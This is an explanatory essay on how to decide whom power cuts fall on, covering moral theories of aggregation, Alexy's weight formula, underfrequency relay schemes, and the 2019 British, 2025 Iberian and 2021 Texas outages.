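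The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems with thresholds. First, nobody has explained convincingly why a threshold should be a thousand lives and not nine hundred. Second, thresholds create perverse cases just below them, where putting one more person in danger could make it permissible to kill an innocent person to save everyone else. An optimiser might exploit the same loophole by letting a shortage grow until it is bad enough to permit a plan that scores better. Engineers can prevent this by making the threshold depend on how severe the emergency would be after the controller had done everything else it could.

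### Putting the worst-off person first

Leximin makes the worst-off person as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. It develops John Rawls's view that social and economic inequalities should bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. The ventilator user is the worst-off person in the example, so the controller chooses B.

Scanlon's contractualism is part of the case for such a rule. It holds that an act is wrong if the principles permitting it cannot be justified to each person individually. As Steuwer explains, the person with the largest complaint then seems to have the best reason to reject a principle. Here that is the ventilator user, who might die, while anyone in B could complain of no more than a dark evening. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now finds serious problems in this formulation but still defends the underlying idea of justifying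 conduct to others.

Leximin takes numbers into account when the worst harms are equal. If B also contained a ventilator user at 1% risk, the worst-off people in the two districts would face the same risk. The controller would then compare the next worst-off people in turn, find that A leaves 18,000 more homes with power, and choose A.

Leximin's weakness is that it gives absolute priority to the worst-off, however little they gain. An agent following it would black out a million homes to reduce one very badly off person's risk from 1% to 0.99%. The result also depends on whether the designer compares whole lives or only losses during the emergency. If whole lives are compared, a ventilator user may be the worst-off person in a city even with the power on, and the agent would then put their smallest inconvenience first. Voorhoeve avoids this absolute priority by making the strength of a person's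 claim depend on how much they stand to gain as well as how badly off they are.

### Giving people equal chances

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) denies that numbers matter in themselves. In his example, one person needs a whole supply of a drug to survive, and five others need a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance, and would do the same if there were fifty people on the other side. He asks for whom five deaths would be worse than one, since nobody would suffer more than one death. John Broome defends lotteries as fair because, when several people have equal claims to something indivisible, a chance of getting it can stand in for a share.

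Most philosophers reject Taurek's conclusion. If numbers don't count, there is no reason not to divert a trolley from one worker towards five. Taurek's argument also relies on people's freedom to put their own lives, or a friend's, before strangers' lives. In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) asks whether what is permissible for the person in danger must also be permissible for a rescuer. A utility has a weak claim to that freedom because it has no friends to favour.

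In the grid example, a coin toss would halve the ventilator user's risk to 0.5%, at an average cost of $490,000. But Taurek proposes the coin toss for people who all stand to lose the same thing. When the harms are unequal, he compares each person's loss with that of any other single person, which favours B here. A lottery makes most sense between districts whose residents face similar losses.

| Rule | Choice | What would change it |
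|---|---|---|
| Minimise total harm | A | A risk above 7.2%, or a home-hour worth less than $1.39 |
| Limited aggregation | B | A risk so small that a household could fairly put its own evening first |
| Constraint with a threshold | B, if the constraint covers a 1% risk | A catastrophe under B |
| Leximin | B | Someone in B who would be equally badly off |
| Coin toss | Either, with equal probability | A decision to weight the lottery |

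### Alexy's weight formula

Judges face a similar problem when one right conflicts with another right or with a public interest. Weighing the two is the last step of the proportionality test, and Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, sets it out as a formula:

Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

Here i is the right that a measure would restrict, and j is the right or interest that the measure would protect.

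- Iᵢ is how severely the measure would restrict i, and Iⱼ is how severely j would suffer without the measure. A light interference scores 1, a moderate one 2 and a serious one 4.
- Wᵢ and Wⱼ are abstract weights, meaning the importance of each side apart from the case at hand. The right to life, for example, weighs more than the general freedom to do as one likes. Alexy suggests the same scale of 1, 2 and 4.
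- Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the reliability of the factual assumptions on each side. Certain facts score 1, plausible ones ½, and ones that are merely not evidently false ¼.
- Wᵢⱼ is the result. Above 1, the right i prevails and the measure is disproportionate. Below 1, the measure may go ahead. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, which leaves discretion to the legislature.

Alexy illustrates the method with a German ruling on tobacco. The Federal Constitutional Court considered compulsory health warnings a light interference with the producers' freedom to pursue their trade, while the danger to health was great. If the other terms are equal, the result is 1 ÷ 4, and the warnings stay.

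Now suppose the measure is option A and i is the ventilator user's right to life. Life scores 4 for intensity and 4 for abstract weight. The formula has no obvious place for a 1% risk, but suppose the controller uses the lowest reliability score, ¼. The numerator is then 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4. The competing interest belongs to the 18,000 extra households that would lose power under B. It has a moderate abstract weight of 2, and their loss is certain.

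- If the controller rates their loss as light, the result is 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and A is disproportionate.
- If it rates the loss as moderate, the result is 4 ÷ 4 = 1, a stalemate.
- If it rates the loss as serious, the result is 4 ÷ 8 = ½, and A may go ahead.

The formula's result depends on whether the combined losses are labelled "light" or "serious". The formula has no term for the number of people, so whoever chooses the label has to decide whether 18,000 light losses add up to a serious one. Philosophers disagree about this same question of aggregation.

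The best-known objection to the formula is that it puts numbers on things nobody can measure. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that there are no rational standards for this kind of weighing, so judges do it "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". Others say the interests being weighed have nothing in common by which to compare them. Alexy answers that judges compare how much each interest matters under the constitution, and give reasons for each rating that others can dispute.

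Alexy also concedes that intensities of interference cannot be measured on a continuous scale and that the numbers only illustrate the structure of a legal argument. *Una vez más* finds broad agreement on the principles behind the formula but considers its mathematical form highly open to criticism. The grid example supports this criticism. If "serious" scored 3 instead of 4, the stalemate would become 2.25 ÷ 4, or about 0.56, and option A would go ahead although no fact had changed.

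The formula is therefore most useful for making a controller, or the people who configure it, state how severe each loss is and how sure they are of the facts. But a result of 0.56 should never decide whether someone's ventilator loses power. The same objection applies to prices of $10 per home-hour and $10 million per life, which are more misleading because they look like measurements.

### Known people and scattered risks

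The example assumes that A contains a known person in danger and B does not. Steuwer uses a series of cases by the philosopher Michael Otsuka to examine whether it matters that the victim is known. In one case, a government can stop a deadly pathogen in two ways. The first would cause Bob Johnson, a Florida resident, to lose a leg. The second would release a dust cloud over California that would kill exactly one of 40 million residents, someone with a rare genetic vulnerability whom nobody can identify in time.

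Steuwer rejects looking only at the odds for each named person, which makes Bob's leg seem more important because every Californian faces a trivial risk of one in 40 million. The vulnerable Californian already exists and is certain to die if the government releases the dust, and not knowing the person's name doesn't weaken their complaint.

In another version, a giant roulette wheel picks the victim at random after the government has decided. Otsuka would still sacrifice Bob's leg. Steuwer thinks the government may now put the Californians at risk, because no particular person is doomed when it chooses. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, finds faults in judging by either people's prospects or outcomes. He proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

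The dust case matters a great deal for option B, because a ventilator user missing from the utility's register resembles the vulnerable Californian. Suppose the register misses, on average, one such user in every 20,000 homes. Option B, which cuts off 20,000 homes, then carries a 1% risk of death. Option A, which cuts off 2,000, carries 1.1%, made up of 1% for the known resident and 0.1% for unregistered users. The risk to life is almost the same, and B cuts off ten times as many homes, so most of the case for B disappears.

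Other dangers, such as falling on dark stairs or starting a fire with a candle, could arise in any home without power. If a four-hour cut adds a one in 1.8 million risk of death per home, that alone makes up the difference between A and B. A utility that considers only its registered patients will therefore underestimate the danger of large, thinly spread outages.

A utility has less excuse for failing to protect someone on its register, but that person's life is no more valuable than an unregistered person's. A rule that protected only registered people would also give the utility a reason not to look for others. The controller should therefore include an estimate of unregistered users in its count for every district, and the utility should have a separate duty to find them.

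### Whether advance agreement makes a rule fair

Taurek accepts that a public rescuer may have a duty to save the larger group. In his example, a volcano threatens an island with many people at its north end and a few at its south end, and the captain of the only Coast Guard ship must decide where to sail first. The ship belongs to everyone, so the captain should follow a policy that everyone could have accepted beforehand. If the islanders don't know where they will be when the volcano erupts, a policy of saving the larger group gives each of them the best chance of being rescued.

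The same reasoning supports option A. Suppose each home counts as one person, and none of the 22,000 people knows which home will be theirs. Under a policy of choosing B, each has a 91% chance of losing power. A policy of choosing A lowers that chance to 9% but adds a one in 2.2 million risk of death. Many people would accept that trade, since they take similar risks when they cross a road.

But Taurek also shows where the argument fails. If most islanders live permanently in the north, the southerners know that the policy will always send the ship away from them. They pay as much for the ship as the northerners do and get less from it. Ventilator users likewise know, before anyone writes the rule, that it will put them at a disadvantage. Telling them they might have been healthy doesn't give them a reason to accept the rule.

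Agreeing on a rule in advance is therefore fairest when no one can predict who will lose, as is the case among healthy households in similar districts. Taurek suggests that people who can predict that they will lose might ask for a more equal policy, a lower contribution or some compensating benefit. For a ventilator user, the obvious benefit is a backup battery.

### A third option that removes the conflict

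Option C is to deliver a battery to the ventilator user and then cut power to the 2,000 homes in option A. If the delivery costs $1,000 and the battery reduces the person's risk to that of their neighbours, the total cost is $81,000, less than half that of A.

All the rules now favor cutting power to fewer homes. This option causes the least total harm, no grave claim competes with the outages, and it breaks no constraint. Under leximin, the worst-off people are now those without power, so fewer outages are better. A coin toss is unnecessary because the ventilator user no longer has more to lose than anyone else. If the battery left that person at even slightly greater risk, a strict leximin controller would still choose B, so a designer who uses leximin needs to set a threshold below which the controller ignores differences in risk.

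The agreement lasts only if the battery arrives and works, so the controller should keep A connected until somebody at the home confirms that the ventilator is running on the battery. If the crew needs an hour, the controller could cut B for that hour and A for the remaining three. That costs $260,000 plus the delivery, far less than cutting B for all four hours. A controller that minimises total harm would still cut A at once if the risk were 1%, but it would wait for the battery if the risk were above about 1.8%.

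A designer can learn more from option C than from another round of argument between A and B. Much of the conflict came from a short list of options, and the utility could have lengthened the list by buying batteries the year before. When no such option exists, a controller can apply the rules in an order:

1. It rejects any action that is almost certain to kill an identified person.
2. It searches for a way to remove grave risks before imposing the cut.
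3. If a grave risk remains on one side, it ignores losses on the other side that are trivial by comparison.
4. It adds up the losses that are left and chooses the smallest total.
5. If the totals are close, it shares the burden by turns or by lot.

This order borrows Nozick's idea that rights limit the pursuit of good results without replacing it. In the example without a battery, it leads to B if the utility has good reason to think that B contains no hidden patients, and to A if B's hidden risk is about as large. Every step also requires a judgment that software cannot make for itself, such as what counts as "grave" or "close".

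### Who should set the weights

If nobody else chooses the weights, engineers will, because an optimiser cannot run without them. Engineers know best what the equipment can do and how long a cut will last, but they have no special insight into what a life is worth. Voorhoeve gives the example of Oregon, which in 1990 set priorities for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Officials recommended putting tooth capping ahead of treatment for fatal appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness, and the public was outraged. The officials' arithmetic may have been sound, but they had adopted a rule that let small benefits outweigh a life.

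Regulators can do better because they can hold hearings, publish their reasons and bind every utility to the same values. They can also revise a number without waiting for a new statute. But they deal with utilities every week and may rarely meet a ventilator user, and they have only the authority the legislature gives them.

Legislatures have the strongest claim to decide which losses the state may impose on people. When Alexy's formula ends in a stalemate, the choice is left to them. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* reports the jurist Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde's view that judges who review statutes for proportionality take a central role away from the democratic process. Peixoto, in *Robert Alexy’s balancing*, examines how much power the method gives a judge to assign weights. A programmer who fills in the same terms gets much of that power with less scrutiny. But a parliament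 cannot assign a weight to each individual feeder, and a majority can override the rights of a small group, as one did with the German law on hijacked aircraft.

Asking the public directly would show whether people accept a rule, as Oregon's officials learned too late. It would not reliably produce a price for an hour without power, and a simple vote would repeat the problem of Taurek's island, where the northerners can always outvote the south. Giving everyone a veto is no better, and Scanlon criticises the philosopher Gerald Gaus for a view that could let one person block a duty to help others because he thinks them undeserving. People who depend on electricity need a guaranteed part in choosing the rule, and officials need to answer their objections with reasons that take their interests into account.

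No single body passes every test, so the work must be divided. The legislature should set the absolute limits and define which harms count as grave. The regulator should set the numerical values within those limits after consulting the public, especially the people most at risk. Engineers should turn the values into settings and report any strange results they produce. An AI agent may propose a change, for instance when a school becomes a shelter, but it should not set weights itself, regardless of the values its language model learned in training.

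The people who approve the weights should also see the decisions those weights lead to. A regulator may find $10 per home-hour and $10 million per life reasonable on paper, but be appalled to learn that, at those values, the controller will cut off a ventilator user who has a 7% risk of dying. Working through a few dozen such cases before approval would reveal these objections while there is still time to change the numbers.

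## Automatic load shedding within seconds

An underfrequency relay disconnects customers before anyone can approve the action, so people have to decide beforehand how far the frequency may fall, how much demand to cut at each step and which feeders to disconnect first.

### Why the frequency falls

The generators in large power stations spin in step with the grid. When one drops out, customers keep drawing the same power, and the missing energy comes from the rotation of the remaining machines. This slows them down and lowers the grid's frequency. Inertia is the machines' resistance to sudden changes in speed. According to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) from Ofgem, the energy regulator, Britain has less inertia than it used to because wind and solar plants have replaced many of the big spinning machines.

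A short formula gives the initial speed of the fall:

Rate of fall = (lost power × nominal frequency) ÷ (2 × stored rotational energy)

In an invented example, a 50 Hz grid stores 200,000 megawatt-seconds of rotational energy and loses 1,000 MW of generation. Its frequency falls at (1,000 × 50) ÷ (2 × 200,000), or 0.125 Hz per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because the energy of a spinning mass depends on the square of its speed, so slowing the machines by 1% releases about 2% of their energy. In this example, a 1% slowdown lowers the frequency by 0.5 Hz and releases about 4,000 megawatt-seconds, enough to cover the loss for four seconds.

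If nothing else responds, the frequency falls in 9.6 seconds to 48.8 Hz, the level at which Britain starts cutting off customers. An operator would have to notice the alarm, work out what had failed, choose the feeders and switch them off in that time. With half the inertia, the operator would have less than five seconds. During the collapse of the Spanish and Portuguese grids in 2025, INESC TEC (2025), a Portuguese research institute, recorded the frequency falling by more than 1.5 Hz per second. At that rate, the same drop would take at most 0.8 seconds.

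### How engineers build a shedding scheme

Each relay measures the frequency locally and needs no message from a control room. Engineers give the relays different settings so that they cut demand in stages, with each stage acting only if the earlier ones have not stopped the frequency from falling. Cutting all of that demand at once would black out people needlessly and could push the frequency too high.

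Britain's scheme, called low frequency demand disconnection, has nine stages. The settings appear in *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a review by the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee, a partnership of government, regulator and industry.

| Stage | Frequency (Hz) | England and Wales | Southern Scotland | Northern Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.80 | 5% | – | – |
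| 2 | 48.75 | 5% | – | – |
| 3 | 48.70 | 10% | – | – |
| 4 | 48.60 | 7.5% | – | 10% |
| 5 | 48.50 | 7.5% | 10% | – |
| 6 | 48.40 | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 7 | 48.20 | 7.5% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 48.00 | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 47.80 | 5% | – | – |
| Total demand | | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Local network companies spread each stage across their areas as evenly as they reasonably can. The stages used to run down to 47 Hz, but in 2007 the industry narrowed them to a 1 Hz range because engineers feared the last stages would act too late.

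In North America, the equivalent rules are in NERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, a standard from the continent's grid-reliability body. Its fifth version, PRC-006-5, went to the US energy regulator for approval in October 2020, according to Electric Reliability Law Blog's *NERC and WECC Submit Joint Petition for Approval of PRC-006-5* (2020). The standard gives most of the work to planning coordinators, the organisations that study how a region's grid will behave:

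- They work out which parts of the grid could break away as electrical islands, and design a scheme that copes when generation in an island falls short of demand by up to 25%.
- In simulations, the frequency has to stay above a set curve for 60 seconds, or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz on a 60 Hz grid.
- They repeat the simulations at least every five years and update their data on the scheme every calendar year.
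- If an island forms and its frequency falls far enough to trigger the scheme, they assess how the scheme performed within a year. If they find a deficiency, they reassess the design within two years of the event.
- Whenever a design fails its assessment, they draw up a plan to correct it.

None of the standard's 15 main requirements deals with which customers lose power, so a scheme could meet them all and still put a hospital in the first stage of load shedding. Planners must answer written comments from the companies that own the relays and the transmission lines, but they don't have to answer comments from the people the feeders supply.

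### The British power cut of 9 August 2019

At 16:52:33 on a Friday, lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line in Cambridgeshire. Protection equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, as it routinely does. But the control system of the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm became unstable, and its output dropped from 799 MW to 62 MW. At the Little Barford gas plant, a steam turbine producing 244 MW shut down because its speed sensors gave conflicting readings. About 150 MW of small generators on local networks also disconnected. According to Ofgem, the grid lost more than 1,130 MW in about a second.

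The frequency was now falling faster than 0.125 Hz per second. Some older small generators had protection that switched them off at that rate, because such a fall can mean that their local network has been disconnected from the main grid. Another 350 to 430 MW was lost this way. This brought the total loss to about 1,500 MW, but the grid operator held reserves for only 1,000 MW.

Those reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 Hz after 25 seconds, and the frequency recovered to 49.2 Hz. About a minute after the lightning, high steam pressure shut down one of Little Barford's gas turbines, removing another 210 MW. More small generators disconnected when the frequency fell to 49 Hz. When it fell past 48.8 Hz, the first stage of relays cut off 1.15 million customers, or 892 MW of demand. The frequency rose above 48.8 Hz again within 200 milliseconds. The operator restored it to 50 Hz within five minutes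 of the strike, and every customer had power again within 45 minutes.

Operators had about a minute before the relays acted, far more than the formula suggests, because the reserves had slowed the fall. The extra time would not have helped them choose whom to disconnect, because they had no live view of the small generators and, until the gas turbine failed, had good reason to think the reserves had worked.

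Holding more reserves is the obvious way to disconnect fewer customers. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee puts the cost of reserves and frequency response at more than £270 million in 2018/19, which customers pay through their bills. It found only one comparable event in the previous 25 years, in May 2008, and asked for a study of the costs and benefits of holding more. Until the amount changes, holding enough reserves for a 1,000 MW loss is also a decision to let the relays disconnect people when the loss is much bigger. Ofgem found that the providers of the fastest reserves delivered 17% less than they should have, but it doubted that full delivery would have prevented the disconnections.

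### Who lost power, and for how much relief

The first stage should have cut 5% of demand but cut about 4%. One reason is that engineers had based the 5% on a cold winter peak, and this happened in August. Another is that the frequency only just crossed the threshold, so some relays never operated because their specifications allowed a small margin of error.

A more troubling problem was that the local companies' relays disconnected 892 MW of demand, but demand on the transmission system fell by only 350 MW. The grid operator inferred that about 550 MW of small generators had disconnected at the same time. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee thought the relays had most likely cut them off along with the homes around them, though it did not rule out another cause. If it was right, about three-fifths of the disconnection did not help the grid. Ofgem also found that some of the generators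 on the disconnected feeders were under contract to help restore the frequency.

A cut like that may fail the suitability step of the proportionality test, because disconnecting a feeder with many solar panels may help little on a bright afternoon. If the panels produce more than the feeder's customers use, cutting it makes the shortage worse.

The relays also cut power to two hospitals, Newcastle airport, a water treatment works and a railway line on Merseyside. The hospitals' backup generators started, but some water pumps failed to switch to their backup supply, which lowered the pressure for about 3,000 customers. The network companies had broken no rule, because the Grid Code, the technical rulebook for the transmission system, did not require them to protect essential services. Ofgem accepted that the companies could hardly protect every such site, since the relays switch whole areas,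 but it expected them to consider keeping critical sites out of the early stages. This expectation seems modest, because the scheme excludes 40% of demand in England and Wales and the first stage disconnects only 5%, so a company usually has other feeders it can use for that stage.

The worst disruption came from the fall in frequency itself. Twenty-nine trains around London shut down when it dropped below 49 Hz, and 22 of them needed a technician to restart them. Rail companies cancelled 371 services. A scheme that started shedding at 49.1 Hz might have kept the trains running, but it would have disconnected homes while the reserves might still have stopped the fall.

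In Scotland, SP Distribution cut 22 MW of demand at 48.8 Hz because someone had entered the wrong relay setting. The relays should have disconnected customers only at 48.5 Hz, so those customers lost power unnecessarily. The company has since corrected the setting.

### Ofgem's enforcement and the review that followed

Hornsea 1's owner and RWE, which owns Little Barford, each agreed to pay £4.5 million because their plants had not kept generating after the lightning. Two network companies owned by UK Power Networks agreed to pay £1.5 million between them because they had reconnected customers before the grid operator told them to, and reconnecting early could have pulled the frequency down again. The companies paid the £10.5 million voluntarily into an industry redress scheme, and Ofgem made no formal ruling on whether anyone had broken the law.

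Two companies paid for reconnecting customers too soon, but none paid for cutting off a hospital. That is defensible, since early reconnection endangered everyone and the hospitals had generators. But it also means that a controller built only to satisfy the enforceable rules would have protected the grid's frequency without trying to keep the hospital connected.

Hornsea 1 received a software update the next day and RWE soon adjusted Little Barford's controls, but changing the load shedding scheme took longer. In January 2020 Ofgem and the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee called for a fundamental review of the scheme. Ofgem wanted it to cover small generators, guidance on essential sites and technology that could target non-essential use more precisely. Ofgem also proposed to consider a licence duty to treat customers fairly during load shedding and to avoid disrupting essential services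 where possible. A separate programme was already changing the oversensitive protection on small generators, and both bodies wanted it to go faster and perhaps further.

### Why shedding did not save Spain and Portugal

Underfrequency relays can correct only a shortage of power, but the Spanish grid's problem on 28 April 2025 was high voltage. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce it and push the voltage up, while some generators absorb it and hold the voltage down. As the voltage rose that day, protection equipment disconnected generators that had been absorbing some of the reactive power, which drove the voltage higher.

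The official inquiry, the Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025), gives millisecond timings for what followed. Relays began disconnecting pumping stations at 12:33:20.24, when the frequency was just under 49.5 Hz. By 12:33:22.04 it had fallen below 48 Hz, the sixth and last threshold for cutting off customers. The whole scheme had taken 1.8 seconds. Less than eight seconds later, mainland Spain had no voltage.

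The inquiry concluded that the shedding followed its design but probably made the overvoltage worse, because every disconnected customer lightened the load on the lines. It did not blame the relays for the blackout. Even after the last stage, instruments recorded voltages more than 20% above normal, so generators would have kept disconnecting anyway. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) likewise concluded that automatic shedding could not stop a blackout of this kind, the first in Europe caused by overvoltage, and recommended updating the automatic defences to deal with fast changes in voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that shedding on the transmission grid had worked correctly but that it lacked the information to judge what had happened on local networks.

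The Spanish scheme disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumping before it reached the thresholds for general demand, and that part of it deserves copying. INESC TEC places interruptible customers, who take part in frequency control, next after pumping. Pumping can usually be delayed, and interruptible customers have agreed to be cut off.

The most useful automation that day would have been automatic switching of shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. Spain's operators used them to help control voltage but switched them by hand. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and manual switching was too slow to add the rest. The NERC standard addresses a related problem by requiring transmission owners to switch such equipment automatically if the shedding plan calls for it to control overvoltage. Designers could make reactor switching the first task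 they give a fast controller, since it doesn't disconnect any customers.

### Fixed relays or adaptive AI

Unlike a fixed relay, an adaptive controller could account for how much power each feeder is drawing and who lives there. In a hypothetical example, the first stage must relieve the grid of 100 MW. Engineers have assigned it to feeders D and E, which carry 60 MW and 50 MW on a winter evening. On a sunny afternoon, customers on D still use 60 MW, but their solar panels supply 45 MW of it. Cutting D and E then deprives customers of 110 MW but relieves the grid of only 65 MW, so the frequency keeps falling and the second stage cuts off more homes. Feeder F is carrying 55 MW and has no solar, so a controller that measured the flows would cut E and F instead, for 105 MW of relief.

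It could also keep up with changes that a five-yearly review would miss, such as a new clinic. And it might have detected before the event that SP Distribution's relays had the wrong setting.

Fixed relays act on a local measurement, so they still work when communications fail, as they may in the emergency that calls for shedding. The effects of their faults also tend to be small. In 2019 some relays failed to operate and others operated too early, yet the scheme stopped the fall in frequency because it consisted of many separate devices. If one AI controller chose all the feeders, a single error could disable the defence of a whole region, and an attacker would need to deceive only one system. In Spain, the controller would also have had only 1.8 seconds to gather measurements from thousands of feeders, choose among them and send out orders.

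Better software would not make up for missing measurements either. Spanish network companies had no actual production data from generators below 1 MW, according to pv magazine. In 2019, most British network companies recorded generation only every half hour. A meter at the head of a feeder shows how much power the feeder is drawing from the grid, which is enough to avoid the mistake with feeder D. But it does not show how many small generators elsewhere will switch off when the frequency drops, and those may account for some of the missing 550 MW.

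Much of the benefit doesn't require AI. A relay that also measured the direction of flow could be set not to cut a feeder that was sending power to the grid. A yearly check of settings against the approved list would catch errors like the one in Scotland.

Where a utility does want the choice of feeders to follow current use, it can separate choosing from switching:

1. Every 15 minutes, say, an optimiser measures the flow on each feeder and proposes which relays to arm for each stage, under a rule that the regulator has approved. An AI agent may suggest changes to the list of critical sites, but a person has to accept them.
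2. A separate conventional program checks that every stage still adds up to its required share, that critical sites are not in the early stages and that the scheme passes a simulated loss of generation.
3. Each relay accepts the new settings only if it can verify them. Otherwise it keeps the last valid ones.
4. When the frequency falls, the relays act alone.

This keeps the old scheme's local trip in a fraction of a second, which worked in 2019, and changes the choice of feeders, which failed. It also adds a weakness, because an attacker who could change the settings might disarm the relays before attacking a power station. The relays should therefore reject any list that leaves a stage with too little load to shed, whoever appears to have sent it.

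A utility could also vary the first stage so that the same streets do not always lose power first. This would be fairer, but it matters less than sparing a hospital or getting the full relief for the grid from each disconnected home, because a British household in the first stage could expect to lose power for less than an hour about once in a decade. Taking turns matters far more when a shortage lasts for days, as it did in Texas in February 2021.

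## Rotating power cuts over hours and days

Rotating outages spread a long power shortage across areas by cutting off each one in turn. The length of each outage depends on the size of the shortage and on how many customers are never cut off.

### From the order to the switch

In Britain, the UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code* (2026) sets out the procedure for shortages that last days or weeks. An industry protocol with similar rules covers shorter ones that operators can see coming at least eight hours ahead. Under the code, the cuts work as follows:

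1. The energy secretary directs the network companies to start disconnecting customers by rota.
2. Each company has already divided its customers into 18 lettered blocks, each with about 5% of its demand. An instruction to cut block A therefore takes a similar share from every company.
3. Protected sites, such as major hospitals, belong to no block and keep their power.
4. Blocks lose power for three hours at a time. By 2 pm each day, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, recommends a plan for the next day. The government confirms it by 3 pm, and the companies have their instructions by 5.30 pm.
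5. The companies stagger the switching to keep supply and demand in balance. If nine blocks come back while nine others go off, the changeover can take an hour.

Suppose Britain can't meet 10% of its electricity demand for 12 hours. Two of the 18 blocks lose power in each three-hour period, so eight lose it once and the other ten keep it. In the next shortage, the cuts start with the ninth block. An automatic controller also needs to record where the last cuts ended, because otherwise it would always start with block A.

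This timetable lets a person approve every plan, even if an optimiser drafts it. The public can also see the plan in advance, which limits how much the optimiser should change it later. Reshuffling the blocks every few minutes might save some energy, but someone who had charged a medical battery for a 6 pm cut could lose power at 4 pm.

### Who is exempt

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decided decades ago which services to exempt from rotating power cuts. Its *Decision No. 91584* normally exempts fire, police and prison services, national defence, larger hospitals, emergency broadcasters and the fuel supply for power stations, among others. In 2001, with blackouts expected that summer, the CPUC extended the exemption from hospitals with at least 100 beds to all acute-care hospitals, as reported in California Healthline's *PUC Exempts All Acute-Care Hospitals from Rolling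 Blackouts*.

The CPUC also added a category for other customers whose exemption was necessary to protect public health and safety. Nearly 10,000 customers applied for it by the June deadline, according to the CPUC. Each applicant stood to gain a lot from an exemption, while everyone else would each bear a small share of the burden.

Texas utilities also protected hospitals and police stations from the power cuts. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint investigation by NERC and the federal energy regulator FERC, found that most of the gas production and processing sites it examined had no protection. Texas has since changed its rules.

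| | Britain | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Those agreed with health officials, such as acute hospitals with emergency departments | All acute-care hospitals | Yes |
| Fuel for power stations | Gas terminals, storage and compressors, in the highest tier | Yes, if critical to running the grid | Since 2021, gas sites that have prepared for extreme weather can qualify |
| Neighbours on a protected site's feeder | The site usually qualifies only if few others share its feeder | Keep their power | Keep their power |
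| People who rely on medical equipment at home | Take their turn | A 2001 plan to warn life-support users beforehand | Utilities must explain how to apply for critical-care status |

The lists also treat backup generators differently. The UK Government expects most applicants to show why they cannot install one. Southern California Edison's *Essential Use Customer Classification and Priority System for Rotating Outages* describes how the utility applies the state's categories. The utility may include an essential site in the rotation if it has a generator, but it always exempts hospitals and licensed nursing facilities.

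In Britain, protected sites must reduce their electricity use to what their critical function needs, and they lose their status if they do not confirm every two years that they still qualify. If the shortage becomes so severe that network companies cannot supply every protected site, they must give priority to keeping people alive and preventing disasters. A controller needs this order of priority as well as the list of protected sites, since it might have to choose between two hospitals.

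### What an exemption costs other people

A simple formula gives the average time each unprotected feeder spends without power:

Hours off = length of the shortage × share of demand to be cut ÷ share of demand available for cutting

In an invented 12-hour shortage of 10% of demand, the results are:

| Protected share of demand | Time off for each unprotected feeder |
|---|---|
| None | 1 hour 12 minutes |
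| 40% | 2 hours |
| 60% | 3 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours |
| 90% | 12 hours |
| 95% | Rotation fails, because cutting every unprotected feeder saves only 5% |

Each new exemption lengthens outages for everyone else, and the increase is larger when more demand is already protected. Protecting another 10% of demand adds 24 minutes to everyone else's outage if 40% is already protected, but six hours if 80% is. A regulator who approves applications one at a time may never notice this, because each application looks harmless. A controller with load data for every feeder could report the added outage time before the regulator decides.

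Much of the protected demand belongs to customers who provide no essential service. If a hospital uses 2 MW on a feeder that carries 10 MW, exempting the hospital also exempts 8 MW of homes and shops. California's ratepayer advocate objected that it was unfair to spare people because they shared a circuit with a small hospital. The CPUC disagreed, saying that the neighbours of every essential customer get the same advantage. The rule is consistent in that sense, but customers on other circuits still lose power more often because of it.

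In Britain, an essential site that shares its line with too many other customers must pay for its own feeder or install a generator. The CPUC ordered utilities to study how to separate essential customers from the rest so that more of the others could be included in the rotation. If separate wiring reduced the protected share from 80% to 40%, everyone else's outage in the example would fall from six hours to two without any hospital losing power.

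### Texas in February 2021

On the evening of 14 February 2021, as an Arctic front moved through Texas, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. Overnight, power stations froze or ran short of gas. At 1:20 am the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut 1,000 MW, and soon after another 1,000 MW, but more generators kept failing. At one point, operators had nine minutes to raise the frequency before relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole grid.

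The cuts saved the grid, but they reached 20,000 MW by 7 pm and lasted nearly three days. Two neighbouring grid operators together cut up to 3,418 MW. FERC and NERC put the total at 23,418 MW, the largest controlled load shedding in US history. The neighbours needed much smaller cuts because they could import power from farther east. Those transfers peaked at nearly 13,000 MW, while ERCOT's links to other grids could carry just over 1,000 MW.

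More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days in freezing weather. At least 210 people died, most in connection with the outages. The causes included hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

Utilities had intended to rotate the cuts. On 15 and 16 February, ERCOT ordered them to shed 14% to 28% of demand. They also had to keep feeders carrying at least 25% of demand switched on, so that underfrequency relays could disconnect them if the frequency dropped. With 28% shed and 25% reserved, rotation fails if critical feeders carry more than the remaining 47%. In a hypothetical case where critical feeders carry 30%, each feeder that is neither critical nor reserved would be off for about 15 hours a day.

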